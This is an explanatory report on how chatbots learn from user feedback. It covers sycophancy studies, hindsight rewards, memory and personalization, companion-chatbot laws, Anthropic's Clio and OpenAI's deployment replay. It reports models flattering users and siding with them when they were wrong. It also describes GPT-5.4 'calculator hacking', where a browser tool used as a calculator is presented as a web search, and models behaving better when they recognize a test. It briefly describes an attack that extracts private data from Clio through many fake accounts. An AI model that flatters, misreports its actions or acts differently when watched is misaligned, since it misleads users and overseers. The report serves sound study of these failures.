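The warm versions' effect on attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. They made people sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on average. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version rather than a cold one.

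Yet the warm versions had no discernible effect on emotional or social health. The estimated difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed emotional topics ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed politics, but no worse than people in a separate study who had chatted only once. The trial is good evidence that attachment can grow without benefit to health, but it doesn't show that the warm chatbots harmed people's health.

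The evidence over longer periods is mostly correlational. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, apparently because users had less contact with other people. The researchers corrected for the 63% who dropped out but couldn't randomize who kept a companion for a year.

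### Advice that takes the user's side

The clearest conflict between how users rate advice and how it affects them comes from advice about personal disputes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of online posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

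The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat people's behavior as justified in half of the conversations and as unjustified in the other half. People who got the agreeable version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize, make amends or change their behavior.

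In the preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that people still rated the agreeable version's answers 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Training on those ratings would make the chatbot agree more, and if people's intentions carried over into behavior, they would apologize less.

But the comparison was with a chatbot that told people they were wrong, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic than usual, rather than from agreement making them less so. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), which involved two of the same researchers, used a neutral chatbot for comparison instead. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal problems in 12 conversations with an agreeable, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or took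 part without a chatbot.

People with the agreeable version became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also came 0.37 points closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. But the study found no significant effect on three of its four main outcomes: how well people felt others understood them, how open they were to being wrong, and how favorably they saw themselves. They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional well-being was no different.

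Another experiment with 1,099 people tested whether one agreeable conversation about a conflict made them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it did neither. This supports the suspicion that criticism explains part of Cheng and colleagues' result, although the two experiments addressed different questions.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions briefly. Most of them (54.6%) preferred to continue with the agreeable one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful.

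*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which participants had 20-minute conversations with a chatbot about health, careers and relationships. Participants reported following the chatbot's advice, but it did not improve their well-being.

### How users rated risky conversations with Claude

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million real conversations with its chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers used a language model to look for "disempowerment", meaning that a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs, with value judgments that aren't really their own, or acting against their own values. Since a transcript seldom shows what a person values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, Claude might confirm that the user is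 the target of a conspiracy, declare a partner "toxic", or write every message in a romance for the user to send.

Severe potential for distorting someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% about software. The model's labels were within one level of a human's in over 95% of cases, but this is not a very demanding test because the scale has four levels.

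The researchers sampled over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was below average when users had acted on the chatbot's words or judgments against their own values, probably because many had already expressed regret. Thumbs-downs can therefore catch some of this harm, but only if the user notices it and comes back to the conversation.

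These are correlations too. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues separately tested whether a reward model would pass this preference on to a chatbot. For each of 360 artificial prompts, they used an Anthropic reward model, trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, to pick the best of up to 32 answers. This barely changed the share of disempowering answers. The reward model was therefore less biased toward such answers than users' ratings were, but it didn't correct the problem either.

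### Rewards that wait for the outcome

If immediate ratings mislead, a company can try to train on something closer to the eventual benefit. Each alternative has costs, and a model could learn to exploit each of them:

| Training target | Main cost | How a model could score well without helping |
|---|---|---|
| A rating given weeks later | Few people answer, and the model has changed by then | Persuade users so thoroughly that they never notice the mistake |
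| A survey once the outcome is known | The company has to find out what the user did and what happened | Recommend easy goals that rarely disappoint |
| Hindsight simulation | A large model has to simulate a decision and its result for each conversation | Steer users toward choices that the simulation overrates |
| A score for supporting the user's own judgment | Someone has to define and grade it | Add "but you know best" to the same advice |

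The Claude data illustrate the danger with delayed ratings. Most users who had adopted false beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, so a survey a month later would probably have counted them as satisfied. Sharma and colleagues also observed the last weakness in the table. Their automatic grader sometimes judged identical advice differently because one answer included a phrase like "but you know best".

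Outcomes also depend on luck. Suppose good career advice works out 60% of the time and poor advice 50%. A company would need about 385 reported outcomes for each kind of advice to tell them apart reliably, according to the sample-size formula for A/B tests. It would also have to decide which of a user's many conversations led to the outcome.

Hindsight simulation avoids the wait. Liang and colleagues trained their shopping assistant as follows:

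1. A language model plays a shopper with a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the assistant about three products.
2. The simulated shopper buys one of them or nothing.
3. A "world model", a language model that predicts consequences, reveals whether the purchase met the requirement.
4. The simulated shopper compares two such experiences and picks the better one.
5. The assistant trains on these choices, either directly with DPO or through a reward model and reinforcement learning.

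The method changes whose beliefs determine the reward. If *s* stands for the facts about the products, *a* for what the shopper does and *U* for how well that choice serves the shopper, then

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}\,[U(s,a)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}\,[U(s,a)]$$

where *b* is what the shopper believes after the conversation and *P* is what the world model predicts without reading it. Let *U* be 1 if the television has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't. A false claim that leaves the shopper 90% sure earns an immediate reward of 0.8, but a hindsight reward of −1.

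In the test with real people, hindsight training led to better purchases as well as fewer regrets. Liang and colleagues scored each decision −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The average was −0.16 with immediate ratings and 0.43 with hindsight. Some of the honesty carried over to other subjects, though sycophancy hardly changed. On tests for made-up facts, the model's score improved from 0.44 to 0.50 after shopping training with hindsight, compared with 0.43 after the same training with immediate ratings.

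Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the world model don't reward the assistant for deceiving the shopper, because nothing the assistant tells the shopper can alter the prediction. But the assistant still influences what the shopper does, so training could favor advice whose results the world model overrates. In the shopping task, a table listed the features of every product, but no such table exists for someone who asks whether to leave a partner, so a simulated future may be little more than a guess.

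### Paternalism and exploitation

If a company trains a chatbot toward anything other than what users like now, people can object that the company is deciding what is good for them. Sharma and colleagues, whose study is about harm, warn that a chatbot can disempower people if it "substitutes its own value judgments for the user's", even when the intentions are good. They acknowledge that users' high ratings "could also reflect a robust human desire to defer". Zuckerberg's view that users are usually right about what they find valuable is a stronger form of the same objection, and many people who protested over GPT-4o would probably agree with him.

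The opposing charge is that companies profit from a human weakness. Kirk and colleagues write that models optimized for short-term appeal "may learn to exploit human susceptibility to social connection". Cheng and colleagues write, "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." They call for outside regulation or accountability because developers have little reason to fix the problem themselves.

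The charge of exploitation is most convincing when people reject their own choice once they know the facts, as most of the misled shoppers did. Telling them that no television in the shop has 8K resolution isn't paternalistic, because it helps them get what they asked for. The charge is weaker for the majority who tried three styles and still wanted the agreeable one. Their choice deserves some respect, but they had only three exchanges with each version, and the appeal of warmth faded over a month in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

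A company can respect a request for a warm tone without rewarding false agreement. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise want the host to learn which foods are like chips and rely less on how much of them people eat, without banning chips. Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that letting people choose a chatbot's personality would be enough, because so many choose the agreeable one.

### Laws on companion chatbots

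American states have mostly settled this dispute by treating adults and children differently. For adults, their laws on companion chatbots mainly require disclosure and help in a crisis. Several of the laws also restrict how a chatbot may keep children engaged.

California's SB 243 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) summarizes the law's rules. Companies must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts, tell minors that they are talking to an AI, remind them to take breaks, and keep sexually explicit material from them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that injured people can sue. The break reminders interrupt long sessions, but they don't stop a company from training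 its chatbot to prolong them.

A stricter bill, AB 1064, would have barred companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause certain other harms. Governor Gavin Newsom did not sign it, though Rogers (2026) quotes him as vowing not to "stand by while companies continue without necessary limits". By the summer of 2026, the state senate had passed another children's safety bill, SB 1119, by 39 to 0, and it was before the Assembly.

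New York requires AI companions to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Its attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon and Washington followed with laws in 2026. Connecticut did too, and its law took effect on 1 October and includes a duty to look for signs of self-harm, according to Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations*.

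Washington's law comes closest to regulating optimization for engagement. It bans "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. The National Law Review gives the examples of excessive praise and prompting a child to come back for more support. *Washington Gov. Ferguson Signs HB 2225 Requiring AI Companion Chatbot Disclosures* lists encouraging a child to keep secrets from parents as another, and gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027.

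These examples concern a chatbot's behavior, not the signals a company trains on. A company could keep using thumbs-ups and return visits as rewards if it made sure these rewards didn't teach the model to flatter children or prompt them to return. The law doesn't stop it from training a chatbot that does both with adults.

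## Memory and adaptation to the individual user

Training on everyone's ratings produces one chatbot for people who want different things. A company can also adapt the chatbot to each person. The simplest way is to store notes about the user and add them to the prompt. The company can also train a reward model whose scores depend on the user, or give each user some model weights of their own.

### Notes, rewards and weights

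Memory systems usually extract short notes from a conversation, retrieve the relevant ones when the user asks something new, and insert them into the prompt (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026, *Recalling Too Well*). The model's weights stay the same.

A user-specific reward model learns from a person's ratings or choices between answers. The company can use the model's scores to pick the best of several drafts for that person, or to train a policy that takes a description of the user as an extra input.

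User-specific weights are usually an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The common method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large one. If the large matrix has 4,096 rows and columns, it has 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices that are eight numbers wide have 65,536 in total.

| | Notes in the prompt | User-specific reward model | User-specific weights |
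|---|---|---|---|
| How feedback gets in | The system writes down what the user said | Choices or ratings change a few numbers that describe the user | Training on the user's history changes the adapter |
| How to inspect it | Read the notes | Compare its scores for test answers | Test the adapted model |
| How to reverse it | Edit or delete a note | Reset the user's numbers | Remove the adapter, or retrain it without the unwanted data |

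If a company also used a person's data to train the parts of the model that all users share, resetting that user's numbers or removing their adapter doesn't remove the data's influence on those shared parts.

### Opposite tastes in one reward model

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use a simple formula for the reward of user *u*:

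$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u), \qquad P_u(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2)\big)$$

- *e*(*x*, *y*) is a long list of numbers in which a language model represents the message and the answer.
- *V* turns this list into a few basic scores. One might roughly measure detail, though learned scores often have no clear meaning.
- *w̄* contains the weights that everyone shares.
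- δ<sub>u</sub> is how user *u* differs from them. If it is zero for everyone, this is an ordinary reward model.

Suppose the only basic score is 1 for a detailed answer and 0 for a concise one, and Ana's total weight on it is 2 while Ben's is −2. Ana then chooses the detailed answer 88% of the time and Ben 12%. If each makes 100 comparisons, they choose the detailed answer in 100 of the 200. The best pooled weight is therefore 0, which predicts a 50% chance that either person will choose the detailed answer, no better than guessing. With δ at 2 for Ana and −2 for Ben, the model predicts each person's choice correctly 88% of the time.

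If three quarters of users are like Ana, the detailed answer wins 69% of comparisons and the pooled weight is about 0.8. Training then favors detailed answers for everyone, including the quarter who usually choose concise ones. Shared tastes don't cancel out. If both Ana and Ben like compliments, the chatbot can learn from a pooled reward to flatter them while learning nothing about length.

The company also has to work out what a new user is like. If half of users are like Ana and half like Ben, someone who chooses a detailed answer once has an 88% chance of being like Ana. After a second such choice, the chance is 98%. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train a neural network to make this kind of estimate. It represents the user's tastes by a hidden variable *z*, and training maximizes

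$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid C_u)}\big[\log P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where *C<sub>u</sub>* is a set of the user's choices, *q* is the resulting estimate of their tastes, and *p* is the assumption before any choices are known. The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second works like the KL penalty, keeping the estimate near the general assumption unless the choices justify a change. On language tasks with conflicting preferences, the method did 10% to 25% better than existing ones.

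Modeling each user's preferences separately has helped more with artificial users than with real people. Eldagla and colleagues created artificial users who disagreed on 37% of answer pairs. A single shared reward predicted 52% of their choices, and a separate reward for each user predicted 91%. On two datasets of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment, the user-specific terms did not reliably improve predictions. In Community Alignment, where users had made a median of 225 comparisons each, removing those terms changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adapting to a new user from five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse.

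When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the data, accuracy on PRISM rose from 54% to 83%, which suggests the method can find strong, consistent preferences. Real preferences may be weaker or depend more on the question. For example, someone may want a long answer about a diagnosis and a short one about the capital of Peru.

An earlier method, *LoRe* (2025), had seemed more promising. It also combines shared basic scores, but its user weights can't be negative, so with only one score it can't represent both Ana and Ben. According to Eldagla and colleagues, a bug in its released data processing affected its reported accuracies. In the new tests on Community Alignment, it scored 3.2 points lower than the reward model it started from.

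### Four million weights or eight numbers

Giving every user an adapter means training each one separately. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (2025) tries to avoid this by having another network generate the adapter. Storing all the adapters is also a problem. According to *PLUME* (2026), an adapter trained on one person's limited history often overfits, learning accidents of the data instead of lasting preferences.

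Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, studied how much of a user's adapter is specific to that user. Each private adapter in their comparison had 4.19 million weights, so storing one for each of a billion users would take about 8.4 petabytes at two bytes per weight. But 32 directions learned from other users' adapters captured 54% to 68% of the squared size of the changes in a new user's adapter, compared with less than 1% for random directions.

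Sui and colleagues therefore put most of the adaptation into shared parts and trained only eight numbers per user, which would take 16 gigabytes to store for a billion people. Having eight numbers instead of four million doesn't make them easier for a user to interpret. The system had the best average result on all 12 measures across six tasks, including predicting the ratings a user would give. The training data were records of users' past behavior, not reactions to a chatbot, so the results don't show that people would like the system's answers better.

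In two of the tasks, differences between requests from the same user accounted for 61% to 83% of the variation in how useful a shared direction was. This supports the idea that what people want depends heavily on what they ask.

### Does memory make chatbots more agreeable?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 38 American college students to use a chatbot for two weeks. They then gave five models ten personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the user had done something wrong. The models saw no history, the student's full conversations, or a memory profile made from them:

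| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

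The profiles came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and that instruction may have mattered more than the profiles' contents. Some models also became more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the user, and for Llama 4 Scout the increase was 15 points. The students had all used the same model, and Jain and colleagues could not test the memory features of commercial chatbots.

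The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. History alone made no significant difference to these ratings for the two models tested. But when a model could infer a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations a quarter to half a point closer to their own views, on a four-point scale.

Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, found that warmth and agreement don't always rise together. They gave nine models invented descriptions of users, with no instruction on how to use them, and had another model compare the answers with unpersonalized ones. If the descriptions made no difference, each figure below would be 50%:

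- For personal advice, the personalized answer was more validating in 66% of comparisons, but it accepted the user's view of the problem more readily in only 27%.
- For Reddit conflicts, it was more validating in 64%, but there was no consistent effect on how much it blamed the user.
- In debates, it was more open to the user's opinion in 70%.

On factual questions, personalization did not systematically increase sycophancy. The result on blame seems to contradict that of Jain and colleagues, who used the same Reddit forum. The missing instruction to personalize may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and descriptions.

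Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a profile matching the user increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points overall, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect. Placement in the prompt also mattered. When about 32,000 tokens of unrelated science and coding questions separated the profile from the user's question, the increase over a prompt with no history was only 2.4 points. The study used synthetic users and questions designed to invite agreement.

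Bensal and colleagues tested three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, with five models. In simulated conversations, a user expressed a mistaken belief, and a later question tested whether the model would adopt it. The researchers counted how often answers that had been correct without any history switched to the user's mistake. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

| What GPT-5.2 saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
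|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The main cause seems to be what the notes leave out. Suppose a user claims that antibiotics cure colds and the chatbot explains why they don't. If the system stores only the user's belief, the chatbot starts the next conversation with a record of the mistake but not of the correction. With Mem0, the rate on moral questions was almost the same whether the chatbot had supported the user (43.7%) or pushed back (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% when the user admitted the mistake.

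Memory also spread correct beliefs. When the user had been right, the notes corrected 72% to 87% of the model's wrong answers to moral questions. Two simple changes reduced sycophancy without making the system worse at remembering facts: including the chatbot's replies when writing notes, and storing a summary of the conversation instead of isolated statements.

The moral results are harder to interpret than the scientific ones, because a model that applies a user's stated values may be doing what the user wants. The researchers chose cases with broad agreement about the right action, but many real moral questions lack it.

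Together, these studies are good evidence that personal context can increase sycophancy, which fits OpenAI's observation that memory had sometimes made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The size of the effect depends so much on the model, the notes and the instructions that no single figure describes it.

### Benefits, and mistakes that only one person sees

*The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) argues that the benefits and risks of personalization are often closely connected. A chatbot that remembers someone's disability or dialect spares them from explaining it each time. Personalization could also keep a chatbot from assuming that everyone shares Western customs, which OpenAI's WebGPT favored when asked what a wedding looks like. But the people whom the default chatbot serves worst may have to do the most work to correct it.

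A chatbot can use the same knowledge to profile users. In Jain and colleagues' study, GPT 4.1 Mini described the political views of 71% of the students at least somewhat accurately, although they had used it for ordinary tasks. Kelley and Riedl tested one model and found that demographic details alone made it more open to the user's opinion. A chatbot could therefore treat people differently because of their age or income without anyone asking it to.

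Personalization may also increase dependence. Kirk and colleagues warn that a particularly useful chatbot can encourage people to rely on it too much. Someone who has spent years teaching a chatbot about their life would also lose more by switching to another one.

Mistakes are harder to find when a chatbot adapts to each user. If a shared model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, many people can see the error and some will report it. If the wrong dose comes from a false note about one patient, nobody else sees it, and the patient may assume the advice suits their case. Personal notes could also make it easier for a model to single out susceptible users, as a model did in Williams and colleagues' simulations.

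Companies can test a memory system by running the same questions with thousands of invented profiles. Private weights are much harder to test because they give every user a slightly different model. Testing a billion adapters with 1,000 questions each would require a trillion answers, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever the adapters changed.

### What users can control

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, or turn memory off. ChatGPT may also list sources under a personalized answer, such as a past chat or email that contributed to it. The summary can omit details, and the sources may not show everything that shaped the answer.

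To remove a fact completely from ChatGPT, the user has to delete it everywhere it appears, including in files and connected apps. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT refer to the information less often but doesn't delete the source. Deleting a chat may not delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the memory doesn't delete the chat. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Users can start a temporary chat without personalization, which doesn't use existing memories or create new ones.

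These controls help most when the user knows that a note is wrong. They do little about a false belief that the user still holds, because a note recording that belief describes the user accurately. In 2026, OpenAI listed three goals for memory: to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current. A system could meet all three and still repeat the user's mistakes.

Users can also write custom instructions, and OpenAI introduced preset personalities with GPT-5. A preset is easier to test than a profile inferred from someone's chats, because the company can check every preset before release. The user also knows they chose it.

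Some limits should be the same for everyone. Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of control, and a lower level can't override a higher one. The law sets the highest level and rules out material such as incitement to genocide. The company sets the second, for example by deciding whether its chatbot may adopt extreme political views. Users control the rest, such as the style and reading level of answers.

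For a reward model, such a limit means choosing the best answer from a permitted set:

$$y^* = \underset{y \in A(x)}{\operatorname{arg\,max}}\; r_u(x,y)$$

Here *A*(*x*) contains the answers that the law and the company allow. The user's feedback changes *r<sub>u</sub>* and therefore how those answers are ranked, but it can't add an answer to the set. If the model has user-specific weights, the company needs to check its answers with a separate system, because those weights could also weaken the model's refusals.

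The three levels are clearest when the harm is to other people. Flattery is legal and mainly harms the person who asked for it, so it could easily end up under users' control. To prevent that, a company has to put accuracy at the second level and let users choose only the tone.

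## Stored conversations: finding failures, privacy and consent

Even when only one user sees a chatbot's mistake, the company usually has a copy of the conversation. Companies search stored conversations for these mistakes and decide for themselves what the chatbot should have done, so they don't have to reward an answer that a user approved of because it was flattering. But this means that a conversation the user thought was private is read again, usually by a language model and sometimes by a person.

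### Clio: groups of similar conversations

Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024), it works in five steps:

1. A model summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, under instructions to leave out private details.
2. An algorithm turns each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and groups summaries whose numbers are close together.
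3. Clio drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.

Private details include anything that could identify a small group, such as a village of 100 people. When Anthropic checked Clio's output for 5,000 real conversations, it found no private information in the final descriptions. On 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. Analyzing 100,000 conversations with Clio costs about $49.

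Clio offers no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from Clio's descriptions of groups of conversations. A minimum group size protects someone only if the other conversations in the group come from other people. An attacker with enough accounts could write dozens of conversations resembling the victim's, so that the group meets the minimum size but its description is mostly about the victim.

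For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the size thresholds and the final check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results back to accounts. One such search found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but by looking at them together Anthropic found a spam operation, which it banned.

Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to find mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often the classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they didn't, the classifiers often flagged harmless requests for help with résumés and Dungeons & Dragons character statistics, and missed translations of sexually explicit text.

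Because Clio finds patterns across many conversations, it can miss a single case of extreme misuse. The privacy thresholds make this more likely because they remove rare conversations whether or not they are harmful. Clio also can't show what users did after the conversation ended.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Clio examines answers that users have already received. OpenAI uses stored conversations to predict how a new model will behave before its release, a method it first described in December 2025. It cuts a recent conversation off after one of the user's messages, has the new model write the next answer, and has another model grade it. After release, OpenAI grades real answers in the same way and compares the rates with its predictions.

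OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so a failure that occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers might have been forecast to occur 15 times.

OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared replay with these prompts on 13 cases in which a failure became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. But for GPT-5.4, replay was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. Many of the 20 rates hardly changed, so replay's own errors mattered more. Among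 the 11 categories that changed by at least 1.5 times, replay had a smaller error than the no-change assumption in eight.

OpenAI's worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a web search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test setup and the live product. Without them, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI later concluded that an automated search of replayed answers would have found it before that release.

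Realistic conversations also make it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested and behave better as a result. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic. It recognized conventional tests, most of them artificial, almost every time.

Replay is poor at finding rare failures. If a failure occurs in a share *p* of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* answers is

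$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A failure that occurs once in ten million answers has a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The user's messages in a replayed conversation are also fixed. They were replies to the old model, so replay can't show a user gradually coming to depend on the new one. Replay would have suited the April 2025 update better, because HH's flattery was visible in single answers, but OpenAI would also have needed a grader for flattery.

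The ChatGPT study covered only users who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and it left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. People may be more likely to opt out or use a temporary chat when they discuss something sensitive, so the sample may contain too few of the conversations in which a bad answer would do the most harm. Outside researchers can try the method on public conversations such as WildChat, but in OpenAI's test the average error on these was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 on recent ChatGPT conversations.

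### From signs of distress to tests and training

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how a company can turn a failure into tests and training examples. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. With 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people.

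These estimates are sensitive to small errors in detection. Suppose that 700 in a million users really are in distress, and that the detector finds 630 of them but also flags one in 2,000 of the others. It then flags about 500 people by mistake, and the estimate is 0.113% instead of 0.07%. OpenAI acknowledged that it had to accept false alarms to catch enough real cases, but didn't publish the number of false alarms. Its detection can also miss people, since signs of risk can be subtle and, as OpenAI later noted, may be spread across several messages.

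To correct the chatbot's answers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad responses and had clinicians review them. Clinicians also wrote ideal responses, which can serve as training examples. OpenAI then retrained the model and tested it on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of the three areas. Its automated grader rated 92% of the new GPT-5's answers about psychosis, mania and similar problems as acceptable, up from 27% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard tests for future models.

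The rise from 27% to 92% may overstate the improvement, because the same guides shaped both the training and the grading. Clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o instead and found that it gave 39% fewer undesirable answers in this area. They agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers, so even experts aren't a perfectly reliable standard. But a clinician can object to an answer that a delusional user would have given a thumbs-up.

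### Who agreed to this?

Most users agreed to training on their chats by not changing a setting. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, analyzed 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The study relied on a notice in Amazon's chatbot, because Amazon's privacy policy didn't mention AI training.

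Business customers usually get privacy by default, while consumers have to ask for it, if they can get it at all. King and colleagues describe this as a two-tier system. The rules are also hard to find. OpenAI's, for example, were spread over six documents.

The study also found that four of the companies appeared to train on data from children. Google required teenagers to opt in, while the other three (Amazon, Meta and OpenAI) allowed accounts from age 13 without describing separate rules for training. Microsoft excluded users under 18 from training, and Anthropic didn't allow them to have accounts.

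Most of these policies date from May 2025, and a policy is only indirect evidence of what a company does. The study also covers a change Anthropic made that August. Anthropic had previously trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in, with exceptions such as feedback and safety reviews. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the change as giving users a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October to keep using Claude. King and colleagues describe the change as a switch from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic also extended storage from 30 days to five years for people who allow training.

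The current rules are in OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Meta describes its use of people's conversations with its AI on a page about training data. For consumer accounts, the main differences are:

| Company | Training on chats | How long the company keeps chats | If a user rates an answer with training turned off |
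|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On by default | Until the user deletes them; temporary chats up to 30 days | It may train on the whole conversation |
| Anthropic | The user chooses at sign-up and can change the setting | Up to 5 years if training is on, 30 days if it is off | It keeps the whole conversation for up to 5 years and may train on it |
| Google | On while the "Keep Activity" setting is on | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to 3 years if a person has reviewed them | It collects the last 24 hours of chats, which staff may review and Google may use to improve its models |
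| Meta | On | No fixed period | No general way to turn training off outside Europe and Brazil, as of 2024 |

The last column matters most for deployment feedback because a user who has opted out of training can undo that choice for a whole conversation, even one about their divorce, by giving a bad answer a thumbs-down. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company separates feedback from the user's ID before using it, but the text may still contain names. Some feedback rules have become stricter over time, as an earlier Anthropic policy kept feedback for ten years, longer than the current one does.

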